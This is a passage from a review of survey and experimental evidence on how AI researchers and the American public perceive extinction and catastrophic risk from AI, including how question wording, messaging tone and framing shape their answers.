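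Field included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. The passages were a summary by Stuart Russell of the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals, an older essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose a little, but not by enough to rule out chance.

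If doubt came mainly from ignorance of the arguments, we might expect a clearer change. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect. People also can't learn a literature in a few minutes of reading. Some participants understood the argument and still disliked it. One wrote that the passage offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another complained that it extended a trend on a graph with no discussion of whether the trend would last.

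### How much risk researchers see

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest series of surveys of AI researchers. It published the fourth round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

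The researchers answered the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment that Kestin and Soares later adapted for their Harvard audience. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% in the 2023 round, and the mean was 18.3%, compared with 16.2%.

The mean is much higher than the median because some people gave very high numbers. The median doubled in a year while the mean hardly moved, so the doubling probably overstates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents move from one round number to the next.

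The spread of the answers is more informative than either average. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers put the probability at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider has no expert consensus to follow. He seems right about the probability, but the researchers agree more about what to do. Portfolio reports that 72% of them wanted more or much more AI safety research, and that group must include many who think extinction unlikely.

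Researchers showed no such agreement on how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10% may still want to go faster, perhaps because the benefits seem larger or because a slowdown seems useless unless every country joins in.

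Researchers were also more concerned about familiar dangers than about a takeover. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% said that the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, but only 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, 3% named existential risk as their primary concern in response to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about biased data.

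The most obvious objection to AI Impacts' figures is that nine in ten of the researchers it invited did not reply. People who are worried or excited about AI may be keener than others to answer a survey about its dangers. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* on the method that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the surveys are. In the 2023 round, it found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This makes bias from the differences it could observe less likely, but it could not tell how worried the non-respondents were.

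The wording of the questions also affects the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in 2023 the researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the full automation of human labour more than 69 years later. In the newest round the gap was still 56 years. The two events sound almost identical, so the researchers cannot have based both dates on one settled forecast. Their estimates of extinction, an event with no precedent, are unlikely to be more stable. The difference between 10% and 18% therefore means very little, but we can reasonably infer that about half of these researchers don't consider the risk negligible.

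The answers were also more than 18 months old at publication and came from people who publish at conferences. Staff at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so the sample probably includes too few of them. This could matter because *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), to which Field contributed, reports that academics were more doubtful than company researchers that AI would improve itself explosively. It is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The difference may be because company researchers know more about the newest systems, or because people who expect explosive progress are more likely to join a company that pursues it. Even so, 20 of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

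Some expert surveys that seem to be about extinction ask about much less severe outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts gave estimates over several rounds and could revise them after seeing the group's responses. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction could therefore give the same estimates.

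There is less evidence on what researchers have thought since the incidents of July 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed, and 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the difference from the 34% who preferred a slower pace in December 2024 could easily be due to chance. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured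 slowing or stopping frontier AI. That share may be higher partly because it includes researchers who favoured stopping.

### The missing question about reputation

None of this shows whether researchers suffer for saying that they are worried. Field's nine statements concern the technology and the value of safety work. He didn't ask respondents whether they had kept quiet to protect their reputation, or whether they would think less of a colleague who talked about extinction. The published results about risk from AI Impacts and Cybernews don't cover reputation either. The most direct evidence of stigma among researchers is therefore still testimony such as Jeff Clune's.

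Some insiders now speak openly about the risk. In autumn 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. A researcher can evidently say this under their own name and keep a job, as Nanda has. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that they are unrepresentative, and anyone too afraid to speak would have declined to appear.

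Asking about stigma directly might not work, since people who are afraid of looking foolish may also be embarrassed to admit it. A list experiment is a standard way to avoid this problem. A random half of the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four and a fifth, such as "I have avoided telling colleagues how worried I am about AI". If the first half agree with 1.9 statements on average and the second half with 2.2, then about 30% agree with the fifth, although nobody has revealed their own answer. The method needs many participants, so Field's sample of 111 would be far too small, but the AI Impacts sample of 1,580 could give a useful estimate.

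### How the question changes the public's answer

Polls can show either that Americans fear extinction from AI or that they don't, depending heavily on how the question is asked. The clearest examples are now dated, as they come from 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation.

YouGov found in spring 2023 that 44% of Americans thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities noticed that the question had no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future. They added time limits in an April poll of 2,444 adults, described in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023). They also asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and how much they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

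| Question to US respondents in 2023 | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | YouGov, July | 70% agreed |
| How concerned are you that AI might end the human race? | YouGov, spring | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction at any time? | YouGov, spring | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| How much do you worry about AI's negative effects in daily life? | Elsey and Moss, April | 28% a fair amount or more |
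| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 50 years? | Elsey and Moss, April | 22% at least moderately likely |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 10 years? | Elsey and Moss, April | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Which of these is the likeliest cause of human extinction? | Elsey and Moss, April | 4% chose AI |

A person could reasonably belong to the larger groups at the top of the table and to none of the smaller ones at the bottom. They might think AI could end humanity in a century or two and want governments to work on the problem, but not worry about it themselves. The 4% is also a strict measure of concern, because a respondent who thought AI almost as dangerous as nuclear war, which 42% chose, would have been counted the same as one who thought AI harmless.

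The 70% figure is probably too high because of agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Some people agree to be polite or to finish the survey quickly, and others because the statement sounds authoritative and they have no view on it. The CAIS sentence is easy to agree with, since few people want to oppose reducing the risk of extinction. In the Rethink Priorities poll mentioned earlier, only 59% agreed with the same sentence.

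Pollsters can estimate the bias towards agreeing by asking about the same policy in opposite directions. In a 2023 supplement to the Sentience Institute's survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development when asked about support, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition. The true shares can't add up to more than 100%, and these add up to 108%. The bias therefore added about eight points, though some of that may be chance, and a majority was in favour either way.

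Small changes in wording had effects of a similar size on support for the proposed pause in AI research. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour across versions of its question, and in one version told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter. Elsey and Moss said just that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and found 51% in favour and 25% opposed. In the AIMS supplement, 69% supported a six-month pause.

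How a survey describes AI may matter even more. Early in 2023, Monmouth University described it to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected it to do more good than harm. Two months later, 48% of the Rethink Priorities sample did. Elsey and Moss suspect that Monmouth's description made people picture something hostile. Monmouth also had only 805 respondents and offered fewer possible answers, so we can't attribute the whole difference to one phrase.

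### Whether people hide their fears from pollsters

Elsey and Moss also checked whether stigma was distorting their results. People might hide a belief in extinction for fear of appearing unhinged, or exaggerate it for fear of appearing naive, but they should have less reason to lie about what other people think. Elsey and Moss therefore asked respondents to estimate what percentage of Americans considered extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents had said they considered it at least moderately likely themselves.

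This could mean that about half of the believers had hidden their view. Elsey and Moss mention this possibility but don't endorse it, because people may overestimate how worried others are or find such an unusual question hard to answer. The average of many guesses about a small percentage also tends to be too high, since nobody can guess less than zero.

The result still counts against pluralistic ignorance, which would have made the guesses too low. They were higher than the share of people who admitted the belief, and even if half of the believers had hidden their view, the average guess would have been about right. But this was one poll in April 2023, before the extinction statement, and it asked about an unusually short period. Respondents might have underestimated how many Americans wanted a pause, or how many feared extinction within fifty years, but Elsey and Moss didn't ask them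 to estimate either.

The survey's sample came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Rethink Priorities weighted the answers so that groups such as men and women counted in proportion to their share of the population. People who do paid tasks online may also be more used to technology than their neighbours, and weighting can't correct for that.

### Polls from 2025 and 2026

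More recent polls suggest that most Americans see AI as a danger to humanity. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, commissioned by Yahoo News in October 2025. In that poll, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for people to control. When YouGov asked a roughly similar question in 2023, the figure for extinction was 44%. Fear of extinction therefore probably grew between the two polls, although "destroy humanity" and "cause human extinction" are not quite the same.

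In March 2025 YouGov had also asked how concerned people were that AI could end the human race, and 37% were concerned, down from 46% in 2023. Oddly, this figure fell while the other rose, and more people in 2025 called the disaster likely than said they were concerned about it. Perhaps opinion changed between March and October, or the wording differed. Many people may also answer such questions without having thought about them much. Elsey and Moss worried about this, and called such answers "pseudo-opinions".

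*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports the institute's poll of 2,000 adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of those polled, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Slow, heavily regulated development was favoured by 73%, and only 5% wanted companies to go as fast as possible. Respondents' highest-rated reasons against advanced AI were extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power.

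The institute campaigns for restrictions, and the wording of some of its questions made them easy to support. It is hard to object to waiting until a technology is "proven safe and controllable", and respondents didn't have to consider what they would give up by waiting. Two-thirds thought that advanced AI would probably cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards, but the phrase "without proper safeguards" partly suggests that answer. The result on the speed of development is stronger evidence, because respondents could have chosen the fastest possible development and hardly any did.

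Organisations that don't campaign on AI risk found dissatisfaction too. Quinnipiac University reported in April 2025 that 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and that 44% expected AI to do more harm than good, against 38% who expected the opposite. In a Pew Research Center survey the same month, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Portfolio cites another Pew result from 2025, in which 17% of American adults and 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. It is therefore misleading to describe experts as alarmed and the public as complacent, at least about AI in general.

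POLITICO commissioned the best available poll from after the July 2026 incidents. The London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. Kommersant's *Politico* reports the total, 63%, as the share who see a real risk.

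The 63% total includes a wide range of opinion. Someone who sees a moderate risk may have a probability of 5% in mind, which is closer to the typical AI researcher's view than to that of the 17% who are nearly certain. The total also isn't comparable with the 53% who told YouGov a year earlier that such a disaster was likely, because people can see a moderate risk of something they don't think is likely. The poll therefore can't show that the incidents made people more afraid. It also came days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a widely reported warning, and a day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Even if the two figures were comparable, we couldn't separate the effect of the attack on Hugging Face from the effect of these warnings.

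In POLITICO's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue, and 22% didn't know. Support for a pause was higher in a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, where 64% favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The difference is probably because POLITICO's respondents could choose between two policies, which reduces agreement bias, since Americans are unlikely to have become less cautious after a summer of alarming news. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites another recent figure, from an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83% favoured regulating or slowing AI, but this is harder to interpret because it could include people who only want labels on fake videos.

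### Gender, income and party

Women have been more cautious about AI than men. In April 2023 Elsey and Moss found that women were more likely to support a pause and federal regulation, while men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, found a similar pattern when it surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, cite this survey. Optimism was concentrated among men and people with higher incomes, while women and people on lower incomes were considerably more worried about AI's negative effects.

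The poll results for women count against one theory of stigma by association. The best-known people who warn about AI are mostly men who work in technology, and the theory is that other people will dismiss the warning for that reason. If so, women should be more sceptical than men. The polls can't show how women would react to a different messenger, but the current messengers evidently haven't stopped them from being cautious about AI.

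People can support caution without believing the whole argument about superintelligence. In 2023 women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, yet more of them wanted a pause. Older Americans also thought superhuman intelligence and extinction less likely than younger Americans did, but the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause. People can favour a pause for other reasons, such as a dislike of being watched or fear for a grandchild's job.

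The evidence on income is less consistent. In the 2023 American poll, people with higher incomes were slightly more likely to worry a little about AI rather than not at all, perhaps because office work seemed most exposed to it. Elsey and Moss asked about daily worry, whereas Seismic's result is about AI's negative effects more generally, so both results may be correct.

Views on AI showed little sign of partisanship in 2023. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of a federal agency to regulate AI, but Elsey and Moss found no difference between the parties on a pause. They suggested this might be because the companies would have imposed the pause on themselves. Republicans named AI as the most likely cause of extinction more often than Democrats did (6% to 3%), mainly because so many Democrats chose climate change.

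By September 2026, a partisan gap had appeared over whether to pause AI development. In a POLITICO poll, 58% of people who had voted for the Democratic candidate in 2024 wanted a pause and 28% wanted development to continue. Among Donald Trump's voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. The two groups differed less about the danger. In each group, 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and 72% of Democratic voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 61% of Trump voters.

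AI risk is therefore becoming somewhat partisan, but the parties' voters don't yet hold opposite views on it. More Trump voters wanted a pause than opposed one, even though Trump has rejected the idea, arguing that America should lead the race. The gap may grow if people take their cues from politicians. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, proposed a ban on superintelligence the same month, so voters on each side now have a prominent position to follow. The trend is uncertain, however, because the 2023 and 2026 polls used different questions and measures of party.

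### Concern and salience

In POLITICO's poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. The other 37% must include people who saw a low risk or had no opinion, as well as any who thought the danger unreal. Scepticism that the danger is real is common in the United States, but it is a minority position, and it can't by itself explain why so much apparent fear leads to so little public pressure.

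Low salience explains more. Respondents to Seismic's survey ranked AI below war and unemployment, but only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. Seismic has an interest in showing that campaigners need a new approach, but Elsey and Moss had found much the same in America two years earlier. In their poll, 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Most people probably don't worry much about nuclear war from day to day either, and Elsey and Moss point out that they had no comparison with other issues, which Seismic's ranking provides.

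Elsey and Moss also looked at which beliefs went together with daily worry. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry. The link was weaker for people who expected extinction within fifty years, and weaker still for those who expected AI to become more intelligent than humans. Elsey and Moss suggest that a lost job is easier to imagine than extinction, and that people can prepare for it. Alternatively, the question about harm and good may have captured every complaint people have about AI.

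Everyday experience may also keep the fear in the background. In the Yahoo News poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles presents this as a puzzle, given that more than half of the public thought AI likely to destroy humanity. But people can rationally hold that fear and still use chatbots, because one person's refusal would not make humanity any safer. Someone who fears climate change may still drive to work for the same reason.

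Some of the concern is probably shallow, however. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 49% expected AI as capable as human experts within two years. In another survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the public expected less progress than experts did in 71% of the forecasts, Portfolio reports. The public's median estimate was that generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the experts' was 18%. It is hard to believe both that AI will soon match human experts and that it will assist with so little work. Many people may have no settled expectations about AI, and so may give whichever answer the question suggests.

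On balance, the American public is concerned about AI but more occupied with other problems. Americans still express concern when survey questions are balanced, though less than the largest percentages suggest. The findings for the other four countries are similar but come from a single survey. Stigma might still discourage some people from raising the subject, but we don't need it to explain why voters who rank AI below war and unemployment seldom talk about extinction. The main weakness of this conclusion is that Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, and AI may have risen in the ranking since the incidents of July 2026. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people to name the most important problems facing their country before mentioning AI.

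## Experiments that vary what people read about AI risk

Reading a warning about catastrophic AI makes people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and in the largest experiments on the question it didn't consistently make them less worried about the harms AI already does. Polls can't establish either point, because even if people who have read a lot about extinction are more worried than others, they may have read about it because they were already worried.

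Random assignment removes the second explanation. If a computer randomly picks who reads the warning, the readers and the control group should be alike on average in age, politics and all other traits, including those nobody measured. Researchers can then estimate the effect by subtracting the control group's average answer from the readers'. Chance may still put a few more worried people in one group, so researchers also calculate a p-value, which is how often a difference at least this large would turn up if the warning had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. Testing many outcomes will produce some low p-values by luck, so careful researchers register their hypotheses in advance and adjust the p-values for the number of tests.

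### Catastrophe headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through the paid-survey website Prolific. One group read five headlines about AI catastrophe, each with a short introduction. Another group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

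Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up an outcome's probability with its severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and impact if the outcome occurred. In the third they used all three measures. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who read the catastrophe headlines and people who read none.

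| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
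| Capability to cause present harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If catastrophe headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates are rises, including the only one that is significant after adjustment. The exception comes from the second experiment, where readers of the catastrophe headlines expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points out of 10. That fall narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. A simple average of the two estimates for impact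 is a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be a very small distraction even if it were real.

A non-significant result doesn't rule out a distraction effect, but the published p-values for the third experiment make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely, for both likelihood and impact. Adjusting for multiple tests is also reasonable here, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. At the usual threshold, three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

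The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. In their discussion, Hoes and Gilardi write that reading about existential risks "does not reduce concern for immediate harms", but when they report the results they say they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was similarly cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and says the distraction claim is untrue. It also objects to Hoes's announcement of the paper, in which she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The post points out that any bias the phrase reveals is against people who fear extinction, so she is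 unlikely to have tilted the result in their favour.

Participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe, even when they had just read about catastrophe. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, although extinction would be far worse than biased software. American voters in the 2024 survey of 18 scenarios did rate existential outcomes as considerably worse. Perhaps Hoes and Gilardi's participants found it hard to say how "significant" an outcome would be when they doubted it could happen.

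### What ratings of concern leave out

On a rating scale, participants can give extinction and biased software 8 out of 10 each, but editors and legislators have limited space and time, so they have to choose which risks to prioritise. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks, which is closer to that choice, but the main article reports only the ratings.

Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read headlines about catastrophe with people who read no headlines. That comparison doesn't capture the information readers lose when an article about extinction replaces one about wrongful arrests, as may happen in ordinary life. The difference between the group that read about catastrophe and the group that read about present harms measures the effect of that replacement, which could be considerable even if catastrophe headlines don't change the concern people already have.

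*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, treats the distraction hypothesis as contested. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, but says the effect on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention is an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

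Researchers cannot randomly assign which parliaments hear about extinction, so the evidence on institutions is observational. The most useful period is 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement suddenly drew attention to catastrophe. Officials and funders continued to address present harms over the following months, which suggests that this attention did not crowd them out. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its five-year grant of 2021. Swoboda and colleagues also observe that recent corporate communications show strong concern about immediate harms that affect a company's brand.

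The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered dangers related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. This division of labour may have been sensible, but campaigners against biased software would still have received less international attention that week.

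However, ChatGPT had made every aspect of AI more prominent, so present harms could have gained attention in 2023 but less than they would have without the warnings. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so Ford may have been considering this one before extinction was in the news. The 2023 record makes a collapse of interest in present harms implausible, but a smaller loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

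### Fearful and hopeful articles

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment on the tone of messages about AI catastrophe, conducted with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of three articles or, in the control group, none. All three articles explained that very powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful one covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

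The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed and then the hopeful article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the fearful article gave existential risk a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who answered 1 was a third of the control group's. This does not fit well with the theory that people deny a danger when it reminds them of death, since denial should have produced more 1s. Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction was the weakest theme in their message test, but they were looking for what might mobilise people rather than how large people think a risk is. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect.

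Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was higher after any of the three articles than in the control group. It was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show which one raised support most. An automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum nevertheless reported that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

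Johanna suggests that the hopeful article did well because readers thought regulation would work. Within the sample, people who felt more fear were more supportive of regulation, as were people who thought it would be effective. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers were more likely to support a pause if they felt afraid and less likely if they felt hopeful. This makes sense, because people who have just read that researchers are making progress have less reason to want development to stop.

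These explanations are less certain than the comparisons between articles, because Johanna randomly assigned the articles but not the emotions. Someone who already disliked AI might feel more fear while reading and also support a pause, without the fear causing the support.

The dissertation also used only one article for each tone. In a comment, a member of the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that some other property of the articles could explain the differences. For instance, the hopeful article gave information about solutions that the fearful one left out, so its readers may have responded to that information rather than the tone. Johanna says that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that the choice of statistical methods was "a bit of a mess".

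More thorough testing takes more time and participants. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes how researchers tested and refined metaphors, appeals to values and other ways of presenting the social effects of AI. Between December 2022 and August 2024, they conducted short interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 people in total.

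### Human-like language and frightening pictures

Some critics think people fear AI because writers describe it as if it were a person. A reader who is told that a model "thinks", "decides" or "wants" may conclude that it has a will of its own. Researchers can test the critics' claim by describing the same systems in different words.

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with American participants between January and May 2026. They compiled packets of seven or eight pages of published articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy, and edited each packet into a version with anthropomorphic language and a version without it. For example, where one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions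 they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. The final sample excluded people who did badly on a reading test and had 815 participants, including 97 who had read a separate "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic and other large-scale harms.

Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data if there is an effect by their probability if there is none. A factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect, and a factor of 1/10 is equally strong evidence that there is none. Bayes factors can therefore distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence, which a p-value can't do.

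Describing AI in human-like terms made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the packets on both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control over AI. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, it was also inconclusive on loss of control. A campaigner therefore can't expect to make readers much more or less afraid by replacing "thinks" with "computes" in one article. Critics may still be right that human-like descriptions mislead people who meet them every day for years.

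After reading the Doomsday packet, which compared AI to "the immense power of nuclear weapons", people thought less well of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). They did not clearly become more worried about losing control of AI, although 97 people may have been too few to detect an increase. Hou and colleagues had expected risk-focused texts to have some effect, citing a 2025 experiment on framing by Palm and colleagues.

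Hou and colleagues compared Doomsday readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers. For safety testing, they also used different questions the second time, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the apparent loss of confidence could come from the questions. They also found that readers of the Doomsday packet described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards, and they called the evidence for this strong. But the Bayes factor they give is 2.671, lower than the 2.893 they call weak elsewhere, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

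*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a research note, describes an earlier experiment in a nationally representative American survey. Participants read a text about AI as either social progress or Pandora's box, and those who read about social progress were more supportive of AI. Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, but the pictures did not affect their opinions on developing, funding or banning AI. The menacing pictures should have increased support for AI if the link with films made its dangers seem absurd, and reduced support if it made them vivid. The experiment did not test whether a film picture makes people take a warning, or the person who gives it, less seriously.

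### The messenger

If stigma by association weakens warnings about AI, the same words should be less convincing from a discredited speaker. The experiment that comes closest to testing this is about the environment.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly showed 2,142 Americans a positive message about AI and the environment, a negative one, or none. They attributed each message to either a scientist or a journalist. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the control group's average was 8.5. The positive messages raised this by about 21 points and the negative ones lowered it by about 29. The choice of messenger made almost no difference. It affected only how much people preferred a fridge with AI in it, and with so many outcomes measured, that one result is probably due to chance.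 They also cite a 2019 study of messages about home heating, in which four kinds of messenger made no difference either.

This suggests that campaigners should worry more about the content of a message than about who signs it. However, scientists and journalists are both ordinary sources of news about technology, and neither carries a label like "doomer". The result might have been different if Brodeur and colleagues had compared a scientist with an activist or the head of an AI company. People also have less reason to suspect the motives of someone who talks about electricity use than those of someone who says the world may end.

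No published experiment seems to have varied the political party of a person who warns about AI catastrophe. The question has become more important since 2023, because American voters have begun to divide by party over an AI pause. A Republican who hears a Democratic senator call for a ban on superintelligence may conclude that AI risk is a Democratic cause. If so, the same words from a Republican would have a different effect, and researchers could measure the difference fairly cheaply.

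The environmental experiment also gives some evidence on whether different worries about AI compete. The negative messages were about energy use, but people who read them also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by about 10 points on the 200-point scale. The positive messages had no wider effect. Hoes and Gilardi saw something similar in their first experiment, when headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing present harms. Perhaps many people have one general attitude to AI, so any bad news about one aspect of it lowers their opinion of the others.

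### Counter-arguments

Most of these experiments gave people only one side of the argument, but outside a survey people soon hear the other. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls in which AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, tested arguments for AI risk on about 570 people. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, including a control, and gave a second estimate. In the first poll, people were much more likely to lower their estimate than to raise it.

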